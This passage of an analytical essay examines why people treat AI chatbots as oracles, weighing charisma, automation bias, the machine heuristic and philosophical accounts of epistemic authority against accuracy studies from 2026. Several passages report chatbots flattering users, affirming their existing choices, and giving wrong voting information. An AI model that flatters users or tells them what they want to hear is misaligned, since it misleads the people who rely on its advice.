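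Shipley explains the mechanism as "generative charisma", a term used in a 2026 article in the journal *Religions*. In Shipley's summary, the chatbot's replies become more personal and seem more insightful with each exchange, until the user experiences it as a uniquely perceptive guide rather than just a tool. Shipley cites a second article in *Religions* for the idea of AI as a "personal guru", and attributes to other scholars the claim that AI becomes charismatic one person at a time. Millions of people can use the same chatbot and each feel that it understands them in particular, whereas a human prophet needs a crowd that agrees on his gifts.

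Shipley's main example is GitaGPT, which gives personal guidance from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, through AI avatars of the god Krishna. The example is slightly awkward because Krishna's authority predates the chatbot. A Hindu who trusts the avatar may be trusting the scripture, which Weber would call traditional authority. A secular user who comes to revere plain ChatGPT would be better evidence of charismatic authority.

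### How repeated proof could mislead

Generative charisma depends on users treating a chatbot's apt replies as proof that it has an exceptional gift. How strongly users should take those replies as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the replies would be if the chatbot had the gift than if it didn't.

Suppose the woman starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the chatbot has rare insight into relationships. It then gives her five replies that strike her as perceptive. She assumes that a chatbot with rare insight would give such a reply 90 per cent of the time, and one without it only 30 per cent of the time. Each reply then triples her odds, and after five of them she should be about 98 per cent sure of its gift. But suppose a chatbot without any rare insight would actually strike her as perceptive 75 per cent of the time. Each reply should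 then multiply her odds by only 1.2, and after five she should be at 38 per cent. (Both figures treat the replies as independent pieces of evidence. They probably aren't, so even 38 is likely to be too high.)

There are good reasons to expect the higher figure of 75 per cent. People tend to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. A chatbot with a memory can make specific statements, because the user has told it about her life. When it mentions that she always gives in to avoid a row, she may find this uncanny and forget that she told it so herself.

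The Chinese emperor's subjects could notice his failures more easily than a chatbot's users can notice its failures. Everyone could see a flood, and everyone took it as evidence about the emperor. If a chatbot gives one user terrible advice about her marriage, its other users don't hear of it. Since each user comes to see the chatbot as charismatic separately and judges it by her own experience, its charisma could survive a rate of failure that would have lost a prophet his followers.

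### What is missing from the comparison

Weber was describing authority over what people do, which he distinguished from influence. He says that someone who sways others through attractiveness or skill in discussion does not thereby have authority over them, and a persuasive chatbot might have only that kind of influence. For Weber, a person obeys when she acts on a command because it was given, whatever she thinks of its merits. A user who leaves her boyfriend because ChatGPT told her to, without weighing its reasons, comes close to this, and her attitude resembles what philosophers call pre-emption. But she presumably doesn't think it would be wrong to ignore ChatGPT, whereas a prophet's followers believe they have a duty to recognize him. The comparison with charisma therefore works better for how users form beliefs than for obedience, and limiting it to beliefs narrows Weber's idea.

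Chatbot users also don't form a group. Shipley concedes that AI has no creed, congregation or membership, and that most users don't think of using it as a religious experience. Shipley replies that charisma can now arise in private. This is coherent, but it gives up the community of followers, which may have sustained much of a charismatic leader's authority. Disciples see one another's devotion and hear one another's stories of miracles, which presumably helps each of them keep believing. A lone user has only her own impressions and the chatbot's replies.

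A few groups do exist. The Link's *Social (Cult)ure*, an article in a student newspaper, describes a movement called Robotheism, whose members exchange "sacred prompts" and believe they have awakened a dormant god in their AI. Their chatbots have named them "spark bearers", which resembles a prophet calling his disciples. The article attributes their belief to "AI psychosis", but Weber would have counted the movement as a case of charisma regardless of the diagnosis. The movement shows that the full pattern of charismatic authority is possible with a chatbot, but we can't infer from it what happens when an ordinary user asks about her boyfriend.

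The lack of a mission seems to me a more serious problem. A prophet tells people to give up their property, leave their families or go to war, and he regards those who ignore him as failing in their duty. A chatbot answers questions and tends to agree with whoever asks them. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) reports that spiritual seekers value AI for giving them "non-judgmental" access to insights, which is not what people usually value in a prophet. Defenders of the comparison could point to the companies instead. Prohl (2026), in *AI and Religion*, notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described AI as a "magical intelligence in the sky", and sees structures typical of religion in how people talk about the technology. But building that intelligence is OpenAI's mission, and the woman with the boyfriend has no part in it beyond perhaps paying for a subscription.

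Defenders of this view might answer that leaders who demand sacrifice are only one kind of charismatic figure. Weber's list also includes people with a reputation for medical or legal wisdom, whom others presumably sought out for help. A chatbot resembles a village healer more than Joan of Arc. I think this is the best reply available, though it makes charisma harder to distinguish from ordinary trust in experts.

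### A product with a price

In Weber's account, purely charismatic leaders reject regular income, whereas chatbots are commercial products. One company charges $1.99 a minute for video calls with an AI avatar of Jesus. Several writers therefore place the authority of algorithms closer to Weber's legal-rational type. *Algorithmic Authority* (2022), a study of Bitcoin, finds that algorithms draw most heavily on legal-rational ideals, so developers have to present them as objective. It allows for some charisma "by proxy", because people speak of Bitcoin's creator in religious language. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes AI's legitimacy as an extension of legal-rational authority, based on apparent neutrality and demonstrated efficiency but without institutions to hold AI accountable.

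That missing accountability is a reason to doubt the label "legal-rational". Legal authority in Weber's sense comes from rules that appoint someone to an office and limit what the holder can order. No rule appoints ChatGPT to judge relationships, and a user who dislikes its verdict has no higher office to appeal to. Being made by a company doesn't give a chatbot legal authority, just as having a publisher doesn't give it to a bestselling guru. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (2025) concludes that Weber's three types don't capture AI and proposes another, "rational-technical" authority, which draws its legitimacy from computational precision and claims of objectivity. This describes many users' attitude quite well but doesn't explain where it comes from.

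In Weber's account of routinisation, devotion to a charismatic leader comes first, and an organisation with salaried disciples grows out of it. OpenAI was already an organisation with investors when ChatGPT gained its first user, so routinisation does not reconcile charisma with commerce in this case.

Weber's problem of succession does have a counterpart in chatbots. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users had found warm, with GPT-5. Some of them protested so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back for a time. If they had cared only about accurate answers, GPT-5 should have satisfied them, because it did better on most tests. Their protest is evidence that they had the personal bond the charisma view requires, but not that they deferred to GPT-4o's judgement, since people can be fond of a companion whose advice they ignore.

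### A personal bond or a detached verdict

Charisma and divination can occur together. Weber counts shamans among the charismatic and mentions oracles as one source of the new obligations that a leader imposes. Both also appear in chatbot use. *spiritual chatbots in uncertain times* describes people who use a general chatbot for introspection, much as others use tarot cards. It also describes DeepakChopra.ai, which presents the program as a famous wellness teacher.

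The two explanations lead to different predictions. If chatbots gain authority as diviners do, a user should trust an answer more when it seems independent of anyone's wishes, including her own. Learning that the chatbot had adapted its reply to her should then weaken her trust. If chatbots gain authority through charisma, learning this should strengthen her trust, because being understood is part of her evidence that the chatbot deserves authority. A warm manner should also increase a chatbot's authority if that authority is charismatic, but have little effect if it is like an oracle's. Experiments with warmer and more flattering models are therefore relevant to comparing the two explanations.

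This view also predicts a different response to failure. The Azande could excuse a bad verdict and keep trusting the oracle. Followers of a charismatic leader also make excuses, and Weber allows that they may tolerate failure for some time, but they eventually blame the leader himself. A user who sees a chatbot as charismatic should therefore lose faith in it after its advice repeatedly turns out badly, provided she can tell that it has.

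A user's choice of chat window may indicate which explanation fits her. Some chatbots offer temporary conversations that don't draw on earlier ones. A woman who opens one so that the chatbot won't be influenced by what she has already told it about her boyfriend wants an oracle's detachment. If she instead returns to a months-long conversation because it "knows" her, the charisma view describes her better.

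## The view that people defer to machines by habit

The explanations based on divination and charisma both depend on the chatbot seeming out of the ordinary. On a plainer view, a woman who takes ChatGPT's word about her boyfriend is acting much like a driver who follows the satnav down a farm track. She saves herself the effort of working things out, and she assumes without much thought that machines are accurate and impartial. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, developed the idea about saving effort for cockpits and control rooms. The idea about assuming machines are accurate and impartial comes from psychologists and communication researchers.

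### Two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, even when the aid is wrong. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. In a commission error, someone follows the aid without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT ten things about her boyfriend, one of which is that he reads her messages. If the reply doesn't mention this and she therefore gives it no more thought, she has made an omission error. If ChatGPT says his short texts show he is losing interest, and she believes it although she knows he is working nights, she has made a commission error.

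*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding experiment, which Skitka describes most fully in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the computer could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the map and gauges were always right.

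Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students who had the computer missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events on average (2.44 out of six), while students without it missed 3 per cent of them. The students with the computer also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

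Aviation Today (2000), a trade publication, wrote that the result should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the computer did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the computer handled properly, and about six fewer on the other 12. If they had relied on it just as heavily whatever its error rate, it would have improved their overall results as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. A habit of following an aid can therefore be a good policy, even though some of the errors it causes look foolish.

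A high opinion of the computer doesn't explain why the students followed it, because they estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. Likewise, a chatbot user who says she knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes may still act on what it tells her. Students who thought the computer gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors. Their opinions may have made them err less, or they may have formed those opinions by checking the gauges and catching more of its mistakes.

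### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system. They attribute both largely to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do at once has to neglect something, and the obvious thing to neglect is the task a machine is already handling. Experience then tends to strengthen the habit. If an aid is right 19 times out of 20, a person who never checks it is misled only once in 20 times, and may not notice even then.

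Responsibility seems to matter too. Skitka reports that in the flight experiment, students who agreed that the computer let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. Her other results fit the attention account less well. If students with the computer had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have stayed on target better than students without one, but they did not do detectably better. They didn't find the session any easier either.

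Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, shows how hard the habit can be to break. Giving a student a co-pilot to help watch the instruments did not reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Telling students they had to check each instruction made no reliable difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

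The attention account doesn't easily explain why someone would defer to a chatbot about a break-up. Unlike a person steering a simulated aircraft, the woman asking about her boyfriend may have thought about little else for weeks. If deference came only from a lack of attention, she would defer most on questions she hardly cares about, such as how to word an email. The habit view can explain oracle use only if she defers to avoid the strain of deciding, rather than to save the time it takes to check.

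### The assumption that machines are objective

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) calls the second part of the habit the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that if a machine made a choice, the choice must be objective. Sundar bases it partly on an earlier experiment with Clifford Nass, in which people rated identical news stories as better when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. The idea resembles Boyer's ostensive detachment, except that nobody has to put on a display, and people only have to notice that they are dealing with a machine.

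However, the participants liked the stories best when they thought other readers had selected them. Sundar attributes this to a separate rule of following the crowd. A chatbot might benefit from both rules if Keane is right that it seems to pool what everybody knows.

Other evidence for the machine heuristic is harder to apply to beliefs. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), 160 people making airline reservations gave their credit card details more readily to a machine agent than to a human one. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, the kind of agent made no difference to people who didn't hold the heuristic. But someone can trust a machine not to steal her card number or gossip without believing that it gives good advice.

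*Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a questionnaire to measure the heuristic, found that people associate machines with being expert, efficient and fair, but also with being rigid and superfluous. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) describes a negative version of the heuristic, in which people assume that machines can't make subtle, subjective judgements. Many people would presumably apply that version to a question about love. The same study, which looked at online content moderation, found that people who distrust other humans tend to be more positive about machines. A user who suspects all her friends of taking sides may therefore be more willing than most to believe a chatbot.

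The heuristic may also be becoming less specific to machines. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who held the machine heuristic more strongly rated the source as more credible, but overall, whether the source was the human or the bot made no detectable difference. The two differed only among people who held the heuristic most strongly, and that result came from an unplanned analysis. If people who consider machines objective also trust human journalists more, the questionnaire may partly measure general trust.

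Sundar expected a human-like interface to weaken the heuristic. Users should then see a chatbot that jokes and sympathises as less objective than a calculator, and so believe it less. The charisma view predicts that they will believe it more.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) provide better evidence in *Algorithm appreciation* that people change their beliefs more for a machine than for other people. They gave participants identical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. The table gives the average weight participants put on the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

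| What participants estimated | Advice from "an algorithm" | Same advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The same, in a later experiment | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Chart positions of pop songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the weight experiments, the advice was 163 pounds, one pound less than the right answer. At the averages in the first row, someone who first guessed 143 would move to 152 if the advice came from an algorithm and to 149 if it came from people. Across the four experiments, labeling the advice as an algorithm's raised the weight people gave it by 0.12 to 0.16, close to the gap that Bailey and colleagues found between advisers who sounded good and advisers who sounded poor. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, the researchers expected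 people to give more weight to the human advice instead.

It is less clear that the preference is a habit. In the first weight experiment, participants who were better with numbers gave the algorithm's advice more weight, which is not what one would expect if mental laziness were the cause. Participants also tended to underuse the advice, moving at most about halfway towards a nearly perfect answer. None of them had seen the algorithm make a mistake, an experience that often lowers people's trust. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who received the algorithm's advice.

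The dating experiment comes closest to what people ask chatbots, but its question was still factual. Participants predicted how attractive and funny a woman called Julia would find a particular man, and how much she would enjoy dinner with him. They didn't have to say whether Julia ought to go out with him.

Reviews of the wider literature suggest that people's preference for machines depends heavily on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. According to MIT Sloan's summary of *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which covers more than 160 studies, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need to be personalised, as in predicting a product's sales. Advice on a break-up does seem to need personalising. A defender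 of the habit view could answer that chatbots personalise their advice by taking in the details of a user's life, but then the user is responding to more than the fact that the chatbot is a machine.

### When the machine gives reasons

The aids in the older experiments gave alerts and numbers. A chatbot also gives reasons and answers questions about what someone ought to do. Both differences are problems for the habit view. A user who reads an argument and finds it convincing has been persuaded, which isn't the same as failing to check. And the rule of thumb that machines are accurate doesn't seem to apply to questions of value.

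Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether the reasons given for advice matter. In May 2023 they asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge if his body will stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument, attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor".

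When ChatGPT argued for pushing the stranger, 70 per cent of participants thought it was right to do so, compared with 27 per cent when it argued against. When ChatGPT gave its advice without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent. Advice attributed to a moral adviser had much the same effect, with 75 and 18 per cent when it included an argument and 78 and 19 per cent when it didn't. Neither including an argument nor attributing the advice to ChatGPT made a statistically detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people took the advice because it offered an easy way out of a dilemma.

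This result supports half of the habit view. People do seem to save themselves effort on moral questions, but they will apparently use any adviser to do it, so neither the machine heuristic nor reverence is needed to explain the result. Participants who followed ChatGPT's reasoned advice rated its moral authority at only 2.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, lower than the 3.19 that followers of the moral adviser gave. However, participants received $1.25 for about five minutes' work and had nothing to lose by answering thoughtlessly about imaginary people.

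In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants in a lottery for £97 decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

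Skitka's students followed a computer they thought mediocre, whereas the participants in Maier and colleagues' study admired ChatGPT even though it had no clear effect on what they did. One reason may be that it affirmed what the participant was already doing in 87 per cent of conversations. Timing may also matter, because people who have already made up their minds save less effort by deferring. Maier and colleagues had participants state a preference before the chat, while participants in the trolley experiment read the advice before giving any answer.

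### Awe and seeking out

The habit of deferring to machines may explain why people accept an answer that is already in front of them. The students in the flight simulator, for instance, hadn't asked for a computer. But habit seems less able to explain why people seek out a chatbot's answers, or why some speak of chatbots with awe.

Defenders of the habit view have a good reply to the objection that people seek out chatbots' advice. A person who wants to be done with a decision will look for the easiest source of advice, and she can consult a chatbot at two in the morning without her friends finding out. She may already have it open for work. Krügel and colleagues think this convenience makes it more tempting to use chatbots to escape moral dilemmas. People also choose algorithms when they have an alternative. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 39 of 52 participants chose to see an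 algorithm's advice rather than another person's.

Awe is harder to explain by habit. The best reply is probably that most deference doesn't involve awe, as the low ratings of ChatGPT's moral authority suggest. This reply concedes that the charisma view better explains groups such as the Robotheists, but the concession is small if most people who ask a chatbot about their relationships feel no more reverence for it than for a satnav.

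Seeking out an algorithm's advice may reflect sound judgement rather than habit, though. In another of Logg's experiments, 66 per cent of participants chose to have their bonus depend on an algorithm's estimate rather than their own. They knew that experienced analysts had built the algorithm and that a more accurate estimate would earn them more money.

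## The view that the trust is mostly earned

Logg's participants seem to have chosen an algorithm because it was likely to be more accurate, which is not very different from choosing a good doctor. On this view, chatbots have authority mainly because they know a great deal and are usually right, and we don't need oracles, prophets or mental laziness to explain it. Experiments are needed to show whether users rely on chatbots more when the chatbots are right. Philosophers were debating when it is reasonable to defer to a better-informed source well before ChatGPT.

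### Replacing one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends pre-emption, the view that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed with them. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz, who developed it for political authority. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Lackey explains it with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver may be in a hurry and worry about a fine, but if he accepts the law's authority, he stops because the light is red and does not weigh his other reasons.

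Zagzebski thinks people may defer to an authority in this way if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves, or that the authority's belief is more likely to survive their own careful reflection. She counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities.

Her main support is the track-record argument, which comes from Raz. Suppose a user gets 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a chatbot gets 80 right, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 44 questions, and the chatbot will be right on 32 of those. If the user always adopts the chatbot's answer, the user gets 80 right. But suppose the user gives some weight to their own opinion and so overrules the chatbot on 11 of the 44, with no skill in choosing which. The user will be right on three of the 11, where the chatbot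 would have been right on eight, so the user's total falls to 75.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75 per cent of the time, a red one flashes otherwise, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People try to match the pattern by choosing green in about 75 per cent of cases, so they are right only about 62 per cent of the time.

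Another argument is that someone who suspects her judgement is biased can't necessarily correct the bias by thinking harder, because it may affect that thinking too. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, considers moral advice useful because it lets a person stop reflecting. The argument has some force for the woman who asks ChatGPT about her boyfriend, since she may be too hurt or too attached to judge well.

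### No defence against a bad authority

Lackey objects that pre-emption would make it rational to believe almost anything. A woman raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will survive her reflection better than her own conclusions would, because the group taught her how to reflect. Or a pastor whom she considers a moral authority may tell her that women are morally inferior to men. Under pre-emption, she is then no longer supposed to use anything she knows about men and women as evidence.

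Zagzebski replies that an outrageous statement can show that the speaker isn't an authority. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient can trust her own belief that the dose is too high over the doctor's judgment. But as Lackey points out, the prescription seems outrageous only when the patient compares it with what she already knows about pills, and pre-emption rules out that kind of weighing. This looks like a decisive objection to the strict version of the view.

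Lackey adds that pre-emption gives no guidance when two authorities disagree. A single chatbot can cause the same difficulty if its answer changes with the wording of the question. People who rely entirely on an authority also have little reason to gather their own evidence, so if they later lose faith in it, they may have almost nothing else to go on.

As for the track record, Lackey proposes following the authority except when one knows that it is wrong, which is a better policy than always deferring. In the example above, suppose the user overrules the chatbot on 11 questions where she has unusually good information, and is right on eight of them. Her total rises to 85, compared with the chatbot's 80. She gains whenever she is right on more than half of the answers she overrules. Raz explicitly assumes that she has no other relevant information, so she would have no way to pick out those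 answers. How much a user should defer therefore depends a good deal on how well she can spot the chatbot's mistakes.

Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers and weigh their word alongside other evidence, as jurors weigh the testimony of expert witnesses on both sides. She argues that this also makes good experts easier to find. A layperson who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains things clearly and listens well.

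That advice works less well for chatbots. They explain things clearly and patiently whether or not they are right, and developers train them to produce replies that people rate highly. A user who judged chatbots by Lackey's signs of a good adviser might well prefer a flattering one. She needs some independent idea of how accurate a chatbot is.

Lange thinks that the objections to pre-emption are even stronger for AI, partly because AI systems show few signs of hesitation when they are wrong. That is less true of current chatbots, which sometimes hedge. Lange's alternative is that users should defer by default unless the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system probably didn't consider. Lange presents this as a way of weighing all the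 evidence, but it is hard to distinguish from pre-emption when none of these exceptions applies, because the user then simply defers.

### Deference in terms of probabilities

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a precise definition of complete deference, which he adapts from Haim Gaifman. A person treats a source as an expert if, on learning that the source's credence in a claim (its degree of confidence) is p, her own credence becomes p as well:

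P(H | the source's credence in H is p) = p

If Elga's weather forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, for instance, so does he.

Suppose the woman moves out of her flat and the landlord keeps her £1,000 deposit. Going to court would cost her £700, which she wouldn't get back even if she won. She thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and ChatGPT's estimate is 90 per cent. If she treats ChatGPT as an expert, she adopts its estimate, her expected winnings are £900, and she should sue. If she averages the two estimates, she gets 65 per cent and expected winnings of £650, so she should not sue. If ChatGPT has all her information and such cases do succeed 90 per cent of the time, she gives up an expected gain of £200 by averaging.

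When a user and ChatGPT are equally confident of a claim, averaging their confidence and deferring to ChatGPT give the same answer, but that answer can be wrong. Suppose she and ChatGPT each start at 50 per cent and each reach 70 per cent on separate evidence. Multiplying the odds (7/3 × 7/3) shows she should be about 84 per cent confident, but averaging and deferring leave her at 70. Staying at 70 makes sense only if ChatGPT's figure already reflected her evidence. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) makes a related objection to Zagzebski, that replacing one's own reasons has odd results when one already shares the authority's belief.

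Often the source lacks something the user knows. Elga imagines that his forecaster gives only a 5 per cent chance of rain because she doesn't know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He shouldn't adopt her 5 per cent. He should adopt whatever credence she would have if she knew about the seeding, and he calls a source that one treats in this way a guru:

P(H | the source has probabilities P′) = P′(H | X)

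Here X stands for the extra information. Treating a chatbot as a guru is easier than treating a forecaster as one, because the user can type in the missing fact and ask again. If she forgot to mention that she had signed a form accepting the deduction, she can add that and see how far the 90 per cent falls. But she has to know which facts matter, and on a subject like her boyfriend, she knows more than she could type in.

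Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to a guru. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Nobody should be certain of their ability to pick good advisers, either. Many experts are also unsure whether they deserve deference, and *Deference done better* shows that the usual principles then fail. It proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using their opinions instead of one's own. By that definition, the woman defers to ChatGPT about her deposit if she would rather use its probabilities than her own to decide whether to sue, whatever the sums involved.

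### Whether an AI system can be an authority

All of this assumes that a chatbot can have authority. Much of the recent debate goes back to the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who in 2025 assessed the arguments for and against recognising "artificial epistemic authorities". Lange, who builds on Hauswald's work, thinks that some AI systems qualify if authority depends on reliability and being better placed to know, but may not if an authority must have beliefs and intend to communicate them. Lange takes it as intuitively clear that AI systems already serve as authorities and concludes that the definitions requiring beliefs are mistaken, though someone who held such a definition would presumably not share the intuition.

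Zagzebski's own position is a little awkward here. McMyler notes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that her first cases are about trusting how another person arrives at a belief, rather than trusting what that person says. That suggests an authority must have beliefs, but she also counts thermometers as authorities, and they have none.

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives two reasons for denying that language models can be authorities. One is that they are "bullshit machines", a phrase that draws on philosophers' use of "bullshit" for talk produced without regard for the truth. The other is that they can't take responsibility or be held accountable for what they say. Hauswald's reply, published by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in early 2026, is titled "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?"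 The question is fair, because people are right to believe thermometers, which have no regard for the truth either.

Another objection is that chatbots aren't accountable for their answers. A doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful, and patients who can't judge her competence directly can take that into account. Accountability therefore matters partly as indirect evidence of reliability. Users don't need that evidence where researchers can measure a chatbot's accuracy, but the lack of it matters more on questions where nobody can.

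Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine take a position in between. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), they deny that high accuracy gives an AI system genuine expertise or obliges people to rely on the system. They work within virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities and character. IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich, summarises their conclusion in its notice *New Publication* as allowing AI only a weak authority in certain contexts. A user who only wants to know whether to believe an answer probably doesn't need to decide whether the system is an expert, because she cares about how often such answers are right.

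### The accuracy record in late 2026

Chatbots' accuracy varies enormously by subject, and in a different way from human accuracy. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and had thirty experts grade the results. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model it is built on, solved seven on its own. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none. Very few users could have solved any of the problems, so a layperson who overruled the best systems on questions like these would nearly always be making a mistake. The same systems were weaker at crediting earlier work. The reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited it adequately.

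Forecasting is closer to everyday judgement. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares professional forecasters with AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that it could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a separate test. De Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close, though he has been working with an AI forecasting company.

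In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so the results above don't show that chatbots in general forecast as well as professionals. But a chatbot can be an authority for someone who forecasts badly even if it doesn't match professionals.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR in November that chatbots were getting voting rules wrong. These rules ought to be easier to get right, since officials publish them. NPR's figures come from Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), which covers seven chatbots and AI search tools. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated,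 and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Other tests have produced very different figures, partly because testers count different things as errors. CyberScoop describes tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which two models' error rates had fallen to zero, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9 per cent of the time. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 guides for the Washington Post and found frequent mistakes, including a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. Many of the mistakes came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. However, *Do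 chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found little evidence that using chatbots leaves people less informed about politics.

An error rate of 14 per cent doesn't by itself make it unreasonable to defer. Zagzebski's test compares the chatbot with what the user would manage on her own. If she would otherwise guess the voter registration deadline, she may well be wrong more often than one time in seven, but she will hardly ever be wrong if she spends two minutes looking it up on the state's election website. The case for deferring is strongest when checking is difficult, as with a long proof, and weakest when checking is easy and a mistake would be serious.

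### From checkable questions to personal ones

The track-record argument works only where people can check past answers. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained, but Sarah McGrath argued in 2008, in a passage that Lackey quotes, that there is no such independent check on moral expertise.

Whether a woman should leave a boyfriend who reads her messages is partly a factual question. Whether he will still be reading them in a year is a forecast, and a system that forecasts elections well might be good at that too, although nobody has tested one on predictions like this. How unhappy she would be without him is also a matter of fact, but she has far more evidence about it than she could type into a chatbot. How much her privacy should count against several good years together is a question of value, and success at mathematics or forecasting is little evidence that a system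 can answer it.

Advice often mixes expert knowledge with value judgements. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, warns that what people present as expert opinion often includes values from outside the expert's field. A doctor who calls an operation "not worth the risk", for instance, combines the odds of survival with a view about what makes a life worth living. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when someone judges matters outside their own field. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, describes a proposed guideline that experts should qualify what they say when listeners might mistake such a judgement for expertise. Listeners have some chance of noticing when a human expert leaves her field, because the field is recognised, but a chatbot answers questions about tenancy law and love in the same window and much the same tone.

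During elections, questions about voting deadlines easily lead to questions about whom to vote for. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when NPR pressed them. A voter can't prove that a chatbot recommended the wrong candidate in the way she can prove that it gave the wrong deadline.

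Defenders of deference can answer that people take personal advice from wise friends without checking their track record. Someone who is well informed and reasons well about many subjects probably reasons better than average about relationships too, and the woman may be a poor judge of her own case. This justifies giving a chatbot's opinion some weight, but not letting it replace her own. Two of Lange's exceptions apply to her question, because nobody has validated chatbots on break-ups and because she has a great deal of information about her boyfriend that the chatbot lacks. If ChatGPT had a good record on tenancy disputes, she could reasonably defer to it on whether to sue her landlord and still treat its view of her boyfriend as just one opinion to consider.

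## How often people use chatbots as oracles

The four explanations lead to different expectations about when people will believe a chatbot. The table gives a rough version of each.

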